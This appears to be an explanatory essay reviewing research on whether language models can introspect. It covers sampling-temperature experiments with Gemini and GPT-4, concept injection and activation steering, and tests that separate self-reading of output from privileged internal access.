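# When language models seem to sense their internal states but may be reading their own odd output

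## Two ways a language model could come to report its own state

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Several research groups have asked whether it can also report correctly on its own state while it runs, an ability they call introspection. One test case is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The other is a concept that an experimenter has inserted into the network's internal numbers, a procedure called concept injection. Models have sometimes answered correctly in both cases. But both manipulations can also leave odd wording in the output, which the model reads as it writes. A correct answer may therefore rest on a signal inside the network or on clues that any reader of the text would have.

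The difference matters in practice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) suggests that models with reliable access to their own states could explain their decisions faithfully. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that if an outsider could have worked out a model's report from the same text, the report is no more useful than an external evaluator's.

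### Scoring, sampling and reading back

A language model receives text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token's position, the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, and revises it in a series of layers. Researchers call these internal numbers activations, and they call the vector passed from layer to layer the residual stream. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at one position draw on earlier positions, so the vector at the last position can carry information from the whole preceding text.

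From that last vector the network computes one score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a miniature case. A customer-service model has read the words "refund order please" and has only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The following formula turns such scores into probabilities:

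p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature and p_i is the probability of choosing token i. The exponential function exp makes every term positive. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For the four tokens the formula gives these values:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
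|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Temperature changes the gaps between token probabilities but not their ranking. The ratio between two probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so a top token that is about three times as likely as the runner-up at T = 1 is about ten times as likely at T = 0.5 and less than twice as likely at T = 2. At T = 1 the formula returns the distribution that the model learned in training. The name comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution has the same form, as *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) points out.

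A procedure called the decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text. The context window, the text a model can use when it picks its next token, therefore fills up with the model's own words.

This is how temperature becomes visible in the text. If the decoder chose among the four tokens forty times, the chance of it picking "deny request" at least once would be about 3% at T = 0.5, 54% at T = 1 and 96% at T = 2. Real text presents a different choice at every step, but the longer a passage generated at a high temperature is, the more likely it is to contain words that a low temperature would almost never produce. A visible trace is any oddity of this kind, from which a reader could infer the internal state.

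The network computes its scores before the temperature is applied, so the temperature cannot affect the calculation at that step. It affects later steps only through the tokens the decoder draws. Suppose a run at T = 0.5 and a run at T = 1.5 happen to produce the same tokens. The network's calculation is deterministic under controlled conditions, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, so both runs would end with identical activations and no internal sign of which temperature was used. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe the same process for Google's Gemini models, in which the temperature shapes the style of the text and the model reasons about that text to reach a report. They add that a model could do this reasoning in a monologue the user does not see. The temperature would still affect the report through sampled tokens,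 including the hidden ones.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Concept injection acts inside the network, before the scores exist. It is a form of activation steering, a family of methods that alter a model's activations while it runs without changing its trained weights. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes running the model on two opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, recording the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracting one set from the other. The resulting vector roughly represents whatever distinguishes the prompts. Lindsey instead records the activations just before the model would answer "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracts the average for a hundred other words.

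Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, write the injection itself as a single addition, which in simplified notation is:

h' = h + α·v

The symbol h stands for the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position. The concept vector v has the same number of entries as h. The factor α is the steering strength, and h' is the altered vector, which the remaining layers process as though the network had computed it. Strengths have no common unit, so a strength of 4 in one laboratory may not match a strength of 4 in another. For example, *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves each concept vector at whatever length the subtraction produced, so the same α changes h more when the vector is longer.

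Injecting a concept vector can change how the candidates rank, which raising the temperature cannot do. In the customer-service example, the last vector is (1.0, 0.5), and the score for looking up the order is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. Adding an invented concept vector, v = (−1, 1), with α = 2 changes the last vector to (−1, 2.5). The score for looking up the order falls to 0.5, while the score for asking for clarification rises from 1.0 to 2.0, the highest of the four. An injection can therefore lead the model to produce words it would otherwise have ranked far down.

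Altering a model's activations can also have an effect that doesn't appear in the text. Attention uses vectors, called keys and values, that the network computed at earlier positions and that current implementations store for reuse. If the experimenter alters the residual stream at one position, the keys and values that later layers compute there also change, and the computation at subsequent positions uses the changed versions. Two runs with identical text can then have different activations, which a change in temperature cannot cause.

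### The same answer by two routes

Suppose an experimenter injects the concept of lighthouses into a model, asks it for tomorrow's weather, and also asks whether anyone has inserted a thought into its processing. The model writes that the morning will be mild with light rain, and that the lighthouse keeper will want a coat. Then it writes, "Yes, I notice an inserted thought, and it is about lighthouses."

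Both parts of that answer are correct. The "yes" is usually called a detection, which is a claim that something was injected, and "lighthouses" an identification, which is a correct naming of the concept. The model could have reached that answer in two ways.

Either route could produce the same transcript. On the text route, the injection made the model mention a lighthouse keeper in the weather forecast. That forecast was already in the context window when the model reached the question about tampering. Nobody had asked for a nautical forecast, so the keeper was out of place, and the model could answer by reading the text and guessing. On the direct route, the altered activations fed into the calculation that produced "yes" and "lighthouses", and the answer would have been the same if the forecast had stopped at the rain and never mentioned the keeper.

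More trials of the same kind do not help distinguish the two routes. If the experimenter injects violins, the forecast may mention a violin case and the answer may name violins. If the experimenter injects nothing, the forecast is plain and the answer is no. A model that only reads its own text could in principle score perfectly over hundreds of such trials, without one false positive (a claim of detection when the experimenter injected nothing). Its reports would even meet the condition that Lindsey calls grounding, which requires that the description change when the internal state changes, because the text it reads changes with the state.

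Lindsey therefore also requires internality, meaning that the state's influence on the report must not pass through the model's sampled output. In the paper's example of a failure, a steered model recognises its obsession with a concept after writing a few sentences. Researchers disagree over whether inferring a state from one's own text counts as introspection, but whether a report relied on that text can be settled separately.

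Even on the direct route, a model can report its state correctly without recognising it. Lindsey imagines stimulating a network so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The network may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" simply because it already tended to say that word. This is less likely to produce a correct answer when the model is asked whether it notices anything unexpected, since a tendency to say "love" does not obviously make a "yes" more likely.

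It might favour one indirectly, though. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "causal bypassing" for cases in which an intervention produces an accurate report that doesn't depend on the state it describes. The post at first exempted the detection question, on the grounds that a vector for text in capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. A commenter replied that a vector for "ocean" may incline the model to mention the ocean soon, and that claiming to detect a thought is a convenient way to introduce the subject. The post now includes a note conceding that detection may not be exempt. So evidence against the text route is not yet evidence that a model has registered something about itself.

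### Three kinds of test

Researchers have three main ways of separating the routes.

The simplest test is to give the same text to an outsider. In the lighthouse case, the experimenter would cut the last sentence, hand the forecast to another reader and ask whether someone had tampered with its author. If outsiders do as well as the model, its report contains only what was already on the page. The essay *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* describes a precedent in human psychology. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson had observers guess the explanations that subjects would give for their own behaviour, and the observers did as well as the subjects.

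Song and colleagues built their temperature experiment on this plan. One model writes a sentence and judges whether its own temperature is high or low. A predictor then receives the sentence, with a description of the prompt behind it, and makes the same judgement. The predictor is sometimes a different model and sometimes a fresh copy of the same one. The fresh copy is needed because a different model might do worse only because it doesn't know the writer's habits, while a copy shares those habits and lacks only what was going on in the original run. By their standard, a model has privileged access if its way of learning about its state is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less.

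A second approach measures the answer before the model has written any text. The experimenter can word the question so that the reply must begin with "yes" or "no", or can read the probabilities of those two words before either is sampled. A method called the logit lens shows the most likely next token at each intermediate layer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inject concepts into the earlier part of a model's context, then use the logit lens alongside the sampled answers. Lindsey applies a looser rule to whole replies, counting a trial as a success only if the model claims detection before, or at the same time as, it first mentions the concept or a closely related one.

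When the model has no text to read, it cannot use the text route. The injection can still make it more likely to say "yes" to anything, so Lindsey injects the same vectors while asking, for example, whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. A failure on this test is also hard to interpret. *Introspection in LLMs*, another LessWrong post, assumes that introspection can happen without output, within one pass through the network, because the two routes become difficult to tell apart once the model reads its own tokens. A commenter objected that one pass allows very little computation, and that a model may carry a process across many tokens without using their content. Such a process would use the direct route but take too long to pass the test.

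The third approach keeps the text fixed and changes the model's internal state. The experimenter writes part of the model's reply (a prefill) so that the words are the same in every condition. In Lindsey's version, the reply is a single arbitrary word chosen by the experimenter. In some trials, the experimenter also adds the matching concept vector to the activations before that word. The model is then asked whether it meant to say the word. Since the transcripts match, any systematic difference in the answers must come from the activations.

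Some of these tests do not suit temperature. A model that has written nothing has no evidence of its temperature unless the prompt states it, and once the experimenter fixes the text, the temperature can no longer influence the report. A useful alternative is to hold the temperature constant and change the text, for instance by asking for a more or less outlandish sentence, and see whether the report changes with the wording.

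In injection experiments, holding the text fixed still leaves one mixed possibility. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a proposal called probability matching, in which a steered model detects an anomaly because the text it reads is unusual given its altered state. For example, a plain weather forecast might register as unusual to a model with lighthouses in its activations, because its altered calculation would have predicted something else. An outsider would see nothing odd in the forecast, and a comparison of matched transcripts would show a real effect of the injection. But the model would have detected the oddity first in the text, and only afterward, if at all, in its own internal state.

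## Gemini and GPT-4 guess the temperature of text they have just written

Temperature is the simpler of the two test cases because it affects the network's internal computation only through the words already generated. Comșa and Shanahan nevertheless found that a model could sometimes report it correctly. They collected their transcripts from Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and 1.5 between October and December 2024. Google has since withdrawn both models from its API.

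### Three prompts about temperature

The temperature transcripts come from Gemini Pro 1.0, whose output varied more across the range of temperatures than its successor's did. The model accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. Comșa and Shanahan used 0.5 as the low setting and 1.5 as the high one. They asked the model to choose between "high" and "low" rather than give a number, because the permitted range differs between providers.

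Their first prompt was "Estimate your LLM sampling temperature", where LLM stands for large language model. At the default setting, Gemini usually replied that it had no sampling temperature. One typical reply said that "traditional language models" have a temperature but that Gemini worked differently. Some replies confused the term with body temperature. Yet when the researchers asked Gemini whether it was an LLM, it said yes. In these replies, Gemini got a general fact about language models wrong and did not estimate its own temperature.

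The second prompt added that Gemini was an LLM with a sampling temperature and asked whether the current value was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini listed the typical signs of each setting and concluded that its own was "relatively low" because its recent responses had been consistent and accurate. But each test took place within a single reply, so the only response Gemini could have examined was the list it had just written. At 1.5, Gemini denied having a temperature, wrote about "shadow parameters" that served a similar purpose, and never gave an estimate. A human reader could have guessed from the eccentric wording of this reply that the temperature was high, but Gemini drew no such conclusion.

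For the third prompt, the researchers had Gemini produce some evidence before guessing its temperature. They told it to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect in a short paragraph on whether its temperature was high or low given that sentence, and finish with the single word HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth," called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents," remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

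Both answers were right, but Comșa and Shanahan say they did not set out to measure accuracy. Their appendix contains ten more replies at the high setting, eight ending in HIGH and two in LOW. They chose these replies to show how much the replies varied and deliberately included the two errors, so eight out of ten is not a success rate.

The ten replies are still useful for locating the visible trace of high temperature. In one, the elephant sentence is ordinary and says that mother elephants protect all the babies in the herd. The reflection that follows soon breaks down into strings of unrelated words before Gemini answers HIGH. The decoder used the same temperature for the whole reply, so by the time Gemini answered, the context window held a good deal of high-temperature text besides the sentence it was supposed to judge. The extra text did not guarantee a correct answer. In another reply,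 Gemini credited elephants with "20-foot memories", described that sentence as rather dull, rambled incoherently for several lines and answered LOW.

The model's verdict is also sampled, which makes errors at the high setting harder to interpret. Suppose that, after reading its own text, a model would answer HIGH nine times as often as LOW at a temperature of 1. At 1.5 the ratio falls to about 4.3, so the model answers LOW roughly 19% of the time. At 0.5, a model that favoured the correct answer just as strongly would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Some of Gemini's mistakes at 1.5 may therefore have come from sampling the answer rather than from misreading the text.

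Correct answers at the low setting are weak evidence for a different reason. Almost every sentence written at 0.5 is plain, so a model that answered LOW after every plain sentence would nearly always be right there. The sentence about the largest land animals appears word for word in two of the low-temperature replies. But plain sentences also occur at 1.5. The second error in the appendix followed a sentence about where mountain elephants prefer to live, which Gemini judged short and simple.

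### Why the temperature report counts and the poem does not

Comșa and Shanahan meant these transcripts to illustrate their definition of introspection. They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it leaves out two traditional requirements, immediacy and privileged access. Immediacy means that nothing stands between a mind and its own states. Privileged access here means that other people can learn about those states only indirectly and with more room for error.

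Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that human introspection meets those requirements either. Some think people work out their own mental states much as they work out anyone else's, for example by interpreting what they have just done. The paper opens with a line from E. M. Forster that fits this view: "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?" A model that judges its temperature by reading its own sentence about elephants would be doing something similar.

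The definition still excludes a lot. In their other case study, the researchers asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini wrote six rhyming lines and then described six stages, from brainstorming to revision. In the last stage, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way to do.

Comșa and Shanahan reject Gemini's report because they think the model was much more likely imitating the many accounts in its training data of how human writers work, which it can do without any link to its own processing. They also consider a more generous reading. "Thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations that represent elephants, and the claim to have chosen a rhyme scheme might refer to the first couplet's influence on later ones. Even the claim about revision might suit a model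 that reasons at length before answering, though this one did not. One reply in the appendix includes the claim that Gemini considered other words for "gentle giants", yet all three printed poems open with that phrase.

Temperature is a better test because humans have no sampling temperature, so there are no human reports of one to copy. The training data also can't include the current value, since whoever calls the model sets it each time. The data probably do contain explanations of temperature and examples of text generated at different settings, which would help a model interpret what it had written. The argument for introspection rests on a causal chain in which the temperature shapes the style of the elephant sentence, the model reasons about that style, and the reasoning produces the verdict.

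This chain is plausible, but a single correct answer cannot establish it. A model that always answered LOW would be right at a temperature of 0.5 even though its answer did not depend on the temperature. To show a connection, the answer has to change with the temperature. It does in the two elephant replies, but those transcripts were chosen as illustrations. They show what a report meeting the definition would look like, but not how often Gemini's reports met it.

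The researchers themselves raise the further objection that a model's only record of a conversation is the text in its context window, so another model given that text could carry on as though it had been there from the beginning. They respond by keeping the sentence and the verdict within one reply, which they regard as the work of a single entity. But an experimenter could also interrupt Gemini after the elephant sentence and have another model write the verdict from the same evidence. Song and colleagues make a similar point, comparing the procedure to taking a sleeping person's temperature and then showing that person the thermometer.

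Comșa and Shanahan accept such indirect methods. They suggest that a model could judge its uncertainty about a question by generating several answers and measuring how far they agree. This would also satisfy the lightweight definition, although an outsider could make the same measurement by asking the model the question several times.

### Temperature is visible only through text

In the elephant experiment, the model could answer correctly only by using its text or by luck. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that the temperature acts only after the network's final layer. It can therefore affect the model's report only through the tokens drawn. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, the report cannot contain more information about the temperature than the text does.

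A model may still be unusually good at reading its own text. As it processes a passage, it computes scores for the possible words at each position, so it could in principle compare each word that appeared with the words it had predicted. A human reader can only notice that a word looks odd. But the scores depend only on the text, so anyone can recover them by running a copy of the model on the same passage.

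### What a single token reveals

A small example shows how such a comparison would work. Suppose the network gives three possible next tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0. The temperature formula turns these scores into the following probabilities at Comșa and Shanahan's two settings:

| Score of the token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1.5 | Evidence from one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.563 | 1.5 to 1 for the low setting |
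| 1 | 0.117 | 0.289 | 2.5 to 1 for the high setting |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.148 | 9.3 to 1 for the high setting |

The last column is the larger probability in each row divided by the smaller. A reader who starts out thinking the two settings equally likely should, after seeing the token with a score of 0, consider the high setting about nine times as likely as the low one. The reader learns very little from seeing the top token, because it is the most common choice at both settings.

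Evidence from successive draws multiplies. If the same choice came up repeatedly, five draws of the top token in a row would favour the low setting by about 8.7 to 1, and one draw of the least likely token would more than cancel them out. This is why a single bizarre word can be strong evidence, while a plain sentence has to be fairly long to provide much. Over twenty draws, the typical evidence would be about 1,000 to 1 for the high setting if the text was written at that setting, and about 100 to 1 for the low setting if it was written at the low one.

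Real text is usually less revealing than this, because many positions have only one sensible continuation. After "Elephants are the largest land animals on", the word "Earth" would be almost certain at either temperature. But a real vocabulary also has a long tail of very unlikely tokens. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a study of how models behave at different temperatures, cites earlier evidence that occasional draws from this tail can spoil a text even at a temperature of 1. Some decoders remove the tail before sampling, which improves the text but would also remove the clearest signs of a high temperature.

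The same reasoning can produce a numerical estimate. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature*, looks for the temperature at which the observed tokens would be most probable. This is the value of T that satisfies the following equation:

sum of the scores of the tokens drawn = sum of the average scores expected at T

At each position, the expected score at a given temperature is the average of the candidates' scores, weighted by their probabilities at that temperature. In the three-token example, it is 1.85 at T = 0.5 and 1.41 at T = 1.5. If ten draws produce the top token six times, the middle one three times and the last one once, their scores average 1.5. The estimated temperature is then about 1.2, where the expected score is also 1.5.

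Mikhaylovskiy tested this method on small and medium-sized models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Each model generated ten texts of 200 tokens at every temperature from almost 0 to 2.4, in steps of 0.1. Estimates based on the generating model's own scores were usually very close to the true temperature. The method failed at very low temperatures because different settings often produced exactly the same text. The estimates also moved away from the true temperature at the high end, and Mikhaylovskiy could not explain why.

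Other models could often estimate the temperature from the text too. Models in the Qwen, Llama and Granite families estimated one another's temperatures reasonably accurately, and did even better within a family. Some other pairings produced systematic overestimates, or estimates almost unrelated to the true temperature. A model may therefore fail to infer the temperature if its predictions differ too much from those of the model that wrote the text.

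Mikhaylovskiy took these models' scores and solved the equation with ordinary software. The models were not asked about temperature. A model that answers in words might not do this calculation, and Gemini's written reflections mention only general features of style, such as whether a sentence is factual or whimsical.

### GPT-4 guesses the temperature of 200 stories

An earlier, informal test of OpenAI's GPT-4 came closer to measuring how well a model can make this judgement in words. Lovre, a user of the forum LessWrong, described the test in comments there. GPT-4 wrote 200 stories, each at a temperature chosen at random between 0.5 and 1.5. After each story, Lovre asked GPT-4 to guess the temperature.

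The correlation between the guesses and the true temperatures was about 0.62, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Lovre also compared the stories in pairs. GPT-4 gave the higher guess to the story with the higher temperature in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Lovre counted ties as half correct, which mattered because GPT-4 tended to guess round numbers. When the two temperatures differed by more than 0.3, the figure rose to 83%.

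These figures measure whether GPT-4 put the stories in the right order, not whether its guesses were correct. If every guess had been 0.3 too low, the correlation and the pair results would have been the same.

Lovre sampled every guess at a temperature of 1, whatever setting had produced the story. In most cases, then, the temperature GPT-4 was trying to name was no longer in use when it answered. Sensing its current setting would not have helped it, yet its guesses still followed the temperature of the stories. Sampling at 1 also avoided a problem in the Gemini transcripts, where the high setting made the verdict itself more random.

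OpenAI's interface allowed temperatures from 0 to 2, but Lovre left out those below 0.5 and above 1.5. Below 0.5, the stories were so similar to the one GPT-4 wrote at 0 that its guesses hardly varied. Mikhaylovskiy's calculation had the same problem. Above 1.5, GPT-4 quickly lost coherence. One story at 1.6 began in "a charming grand country" with glistening rivers but soon turned into a jumble of several languages and fragments of computer code. Lovre considered such stories too easy to recognise. Including them would probably have raised the correlation, but mostly by adding cases with obvious answers.

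Lovre would have preferred to show GPT-4 two stories at a time and ask which had the higher temperature, instead of asking for numbers, because this would give a simple accuracy score. Lovre had also meant to give people the same task, but never did. Without a comparison with people or another model, the results show that the stories contained usable clues to their temperature, but not that having written them made GPT-4 better at reading those clues.

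## Factual and crazy sentences separate writing style from temperature

High temperatures tend to produce odd sentences, so a model that answers HIGH whenever its sentence looks odd will often be right. Song and colleagues tested whether such answers depend on the temperature or only on the oddness by asking for plain and odd sentences at every temperature setting. They ran the experiments in late June 2025 and released the paper that August. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists it for 2026 with the same abstract.

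### Nine requests at 21 temperatures

Google had withdrawn the Gemini models used in the elephant dialogues, so Song and colleagues tested four others: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. They kept most of the earlier prompt, including the final HIGH or LOW answer. This time they asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They expected both crazy sentences and unusual subjects to make HIGH more likely.

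Each model answered all nine requests three times at every temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1. That makes 567 replies per model.

All four models nearly always answered HIGH when the prompt asked for a crazy sentence and LOW when it asked for a factual one. The subject of the sentence mattered less, though three of the four answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. Answering HIGH after a crazy sentence is most clearly wrong at a temperature of 0, the lowest setting, where the decoder always takes the token with the highest score.

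In the Gemini dialogues, style and temperature changed together. Here the request changed style independently of temperature, and the reports followed style. This is good evidence that the models were not tracking temperature, but it doesn't show what they based their reports on. The word "crazy" was in the context window alongside the resulting sentence, so a model could have answered HIGH without using its own sentence. An experimenter could test this by asking for a crazy sentence and prefilling a dull one.

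Song and colleagues left out replies that did not end in a valid verdict. These were probably most common at the highest temperatures, where text tends to break down, so the analysis may have lost some of the replies with the clearest signs of their temperature.

### Authors and outsiders judge the same sentences

In the second study, Song and colleagues had all four models judge one another's sentences, and had a fresh copy of each model judge that model's own. They used only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above.

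Neither the models judging their own temperature nor the outside judges were more accurate than random guessing. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than other models, and neither did their copies.

The two tasks also differed in other ways. The author gave its verdict at the same temperature at which it wrote its sentence, up to 2, while the outside judges ran at 0. This would have hurt the author because, as with Gemini, a higher temperature adds errors. A model that favoured the right answer by nine to one at a temperature of 1 would be wrong a quarter of the time at 2, and never at 0. But the author could also see the paragraph of reflection it had just written at the same temperature, which could have helped it. The outside judges could not see that paragraph.

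### Why everyone scored 50%

A model whose answers depend only on style must score 50% in this experiment. The second study used six low temperatures and six high ones. With nine requests and three runs each, this gives up to 324 sentences per author, or 108 in each style, half of them written at low temperatures. A model that answers HIGH to every crazy sentence gets 54 right and 54 wrong, as does one that answers LOW to every factual sentence. On the neutral sentences, a model that ignores the temperature will also average 54 right out of 108.

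More generally, when half of the sentences come from high temperatures:

accuracy = 1/2 + (h_high − h_low) / 2

Here h_high is the share of high-temperature sentences that the model labels HIGH, and h_low is the share of low-temperature sentences that it labels HIGH. A score of 50% means the two shares were equal.

The reported score is therefore a real but limited finding. A model that could reliably work out its temperature would have answered LOW after a crazy sentence at 0.2 and HIGH after a factual one at 1.8, and would have scored close to 100%. None of the four models did this, though the prompt may have discouraged it with the instruction to judge their temperature "given the sentence you wrote".

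A weaker ability could have gone unnoticed. Suppose a model labelled 70% of the high-temperature neutral sentences HIGH, but 40% of the low-temperature ones. It would score 65% on neutral sentences. If it still judged the factual and crazy sentences by style alone, its overall score would be 55%. Guessing on 324 sentences would score between about 45% and 55% in roughly 95 of 100 experiments, so this result would be hard to tell from luck.

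The tie between authors and outsiders shows even less. Style carried no information about temperature in this design, so if all the judges relied on it, the study didn't test who was better at reading the signs of temperature. Testing that requires sentences whose temperature at least some judges can identify correctly.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in predicting whether a model's answers are correct. Predictions based on the model's own internal representations tend to do about as well as predictions based on another model's, because models mostly get the same questions right. When the researchers looked only at questions where the models disagreed, a model's own representations did better on factual knowledge, but not on mathematics. An analysis of temperature reports might need a similar restriction, for example to neutral requests.

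Later work has sometimes overstated what this tie shows. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) write in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that an outside model could infer the temperature from the prompt and the sentence. But Song and colleagues found that outside models scored no better than chance, and that the models that wrote the sentences failed too.

### Why GPT-4 did better with stories

In Lovre's test, by contrast, GPT-4 usually gave the higher guess to whichever of two stories was generated at the higher temperature. The results are compatible because the texts varied for different reasons. Lovre kept asking for a story, so temperature could account for much of the variation in how odd the stories were, and treating odd text as a sign of high temperature works. That approach fails in Song and colleagues' experiment because the requests themselves made some sentences much odder than others.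 Stories also contain more evidence than single sentences because they are longer.

The scoring differed as well. Imagine a model that rates the oddness of a sentence from 0 to 10 and answers HIGH above 5:

| Requested style | Rating at low temperature | Rating at high temperature | Verdict at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1 | 3 | LOW |
| Crazy | 7 | 9 | HIGH |

This model ranks the two temperatures correctly within each style, yet half of its answers are wrong. Lovre asked for numbers, which preserve such a ranking, but Song and colleagues asked for one of two words, which can hide it. If they had shown the models two crazy sentences and asked which came from the higher temperature, some might have done better than chance.

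A test that combined Lovre's long texts and single request with Song and colleagues' outside readers would give a more informative comparison.

### Is a text-based report introspection?

Song and colleagues also disagree with Comșa and Shanahan about what "introspection" should mean. Their "thicker" definition requires privileged access, meaning that an AI system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less.

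The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation, which rules out the person who set the temperature. The process only has to be better than the third party's, not perfect. Computation is measured by the amount of calculation involved, so running the same process on inefficient hardware does not increase it. Song and colleagues would allow an exception for very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron, which a model might access with little computation but without introspecting in any ordinary sense.

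This test is harder than the one in their second study. A model would have to beat every method that takes as little computation, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), not just three other models and a copy of itself. For instance, an outsider might ask the model the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Singh and colleagues note that a model's advantage over an observer who sees one conversation can disappear once the observer can collect more answers. The judges in the second study saw only one sentence at a time.

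Song and colleagues use the example of a sleeping person's thermometer to argue that the lightweight definition is too generous. Suppose the person wakes up, looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. A causal chain runs from the fever to the reading to the accurate report. But the person has only read a thermometer that anyone else in the room could have read.

Comșa and Shanahan could reply that their definition also requires the report to be based on the system's internal activity at the time, whereas the thermometer reading comes from outside and was taken earlier. That difference distinguishes the two cases, but it does not give Gemini any evidence that an outsider lacks.

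Comșa and Shanahan's stronger defence draws on theories that people know their own minds by inference, for example by simulating what they would do next or talking a situation through in their heads. Singh and colleagues associate these theories with the philosopher Peter Carruthers, among others, and contrast them with theories in which the mind can represent its own states directly. If the inferential view is right, a conclusion about one's own mind can count as introspection even if an outsider could draw the same conclusion. Comșa and Shanahan take no position on whether the view is right about humans, and argue only that it is a substantial account that fits language models.

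The choice of definition matters less for the second study than it might seem, because reports that ignore the temperature are accurate only by luck and so fail even the lightweight definition. Song and colleagues conclude that their results undermine the claim that a causal process runs from internal state to self-report. That conclusion holds for their sentences, but it cannot hold for every text-based report, because GPT-4's guesses about its stories did vary with the temperature.

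Aoki and colleagues offer a stricter definition that doesn't consider how much computation is used. They say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if an observer who sees only its input and output cannot reliably recover the quantity, while the model can because its internal states encode it. Temperature is a poor candidate because it leaves no trace beyond the sampled text. The model that wrote the text could at most show that it reads that text more skillfully or efficiently than an observer does.

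### A report about the wrong model

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova raises an objection that would apply even if every temperature report were correct. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed that people who feel hungry may be wrong about what they feel, but they cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Zakharova argues that temperature reports lack it, because when a model judges by its text, the question "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" always makes sense.

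An experimenter could cause this mistake by inserting one model's writing into another model's reply. Suppose the first model writes a wild sentence about elephants at a temperature of 1.5. The experimenter inserts it into the reply of a second model running at 0.5, then asks the second model about its own temperature. If its answer is based on style, it will answer HIGH, which describes the first model's temperature instead of its own.

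Zakharova compares this to a person who writes a paragraph and then tries to tell from it whether they were confident or anxious. They could reason the same way about a stranger's paragraph. Their evidence about the writer is public, and it does not show that they are the writer.

How much this counts against Comșa and Shanahan depends on the same dispute about human self-knowledge. Zakharova acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether introspection must have this immunity and what would explain it. On the inferential view, people judge themselves by their behaviour, so they might well mistake someone else's behaviour for their own. The objection shows that a temperature report is unlike a feeling of hunger, but Comșa and Shanahan can accept that.

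Zakharova also suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output, much as Song and colleagues did. But even if they did, the objection would remain, because a model could be unusually good at reading its own prose and still be fooled by substitute text.

### Comparing each word with its probability

The model that wrote a text could have a real advantage if it compared each sampled token with its own predictions. This would also correct the mistake in the first study, because the predictions take the request into account.

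Suppose a sentence begins "The elephant ate a", and the model considers three next words. After a request for a crazy sentence, "trombone" has a score of 3, "piano" 2 and "banana" 0. The decoder would pick "trombone" 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 61% at 1.5. The word is about 1.4 times as likely at the low setting, so it is weak evidence for that setting. After a request for a factual sentence, the scores might be 3 for "banana", 2 for "mango" and 0 for "trombone". "Trombone" is then about 38 times as likely at the high setting, so it is strong evidence for a high temperature. A reader who notices only that elephants do not eat trombones would answer HIGH both times.

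Mikhaylovskiy's software makes this kind of comparison. A language model might also make it while writing and then put the result into words, but neither Song and colleagues' results nor Lovre's show that one does. The structure of the network makes this harder. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, but the final scores come after the last layer and do not feed back into the network. A model would have to rely on an earlier, less complete version of its predictions.

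The author's advantage would be clearest over a different model, which would make different predictions. The author might also have an advantage over the copies in the second study. They read the sentence as part of a question about its temperature, not as the continuation of the original request, so their predictions for each word would not match the author's. An outsider could remove this difference by running a copy on the original prompt and sentence. Whether the author would still have an advantage under the thicker definition depends on how one counts computation, since the outsider has to repeat a calculation that the author already did in order to write.

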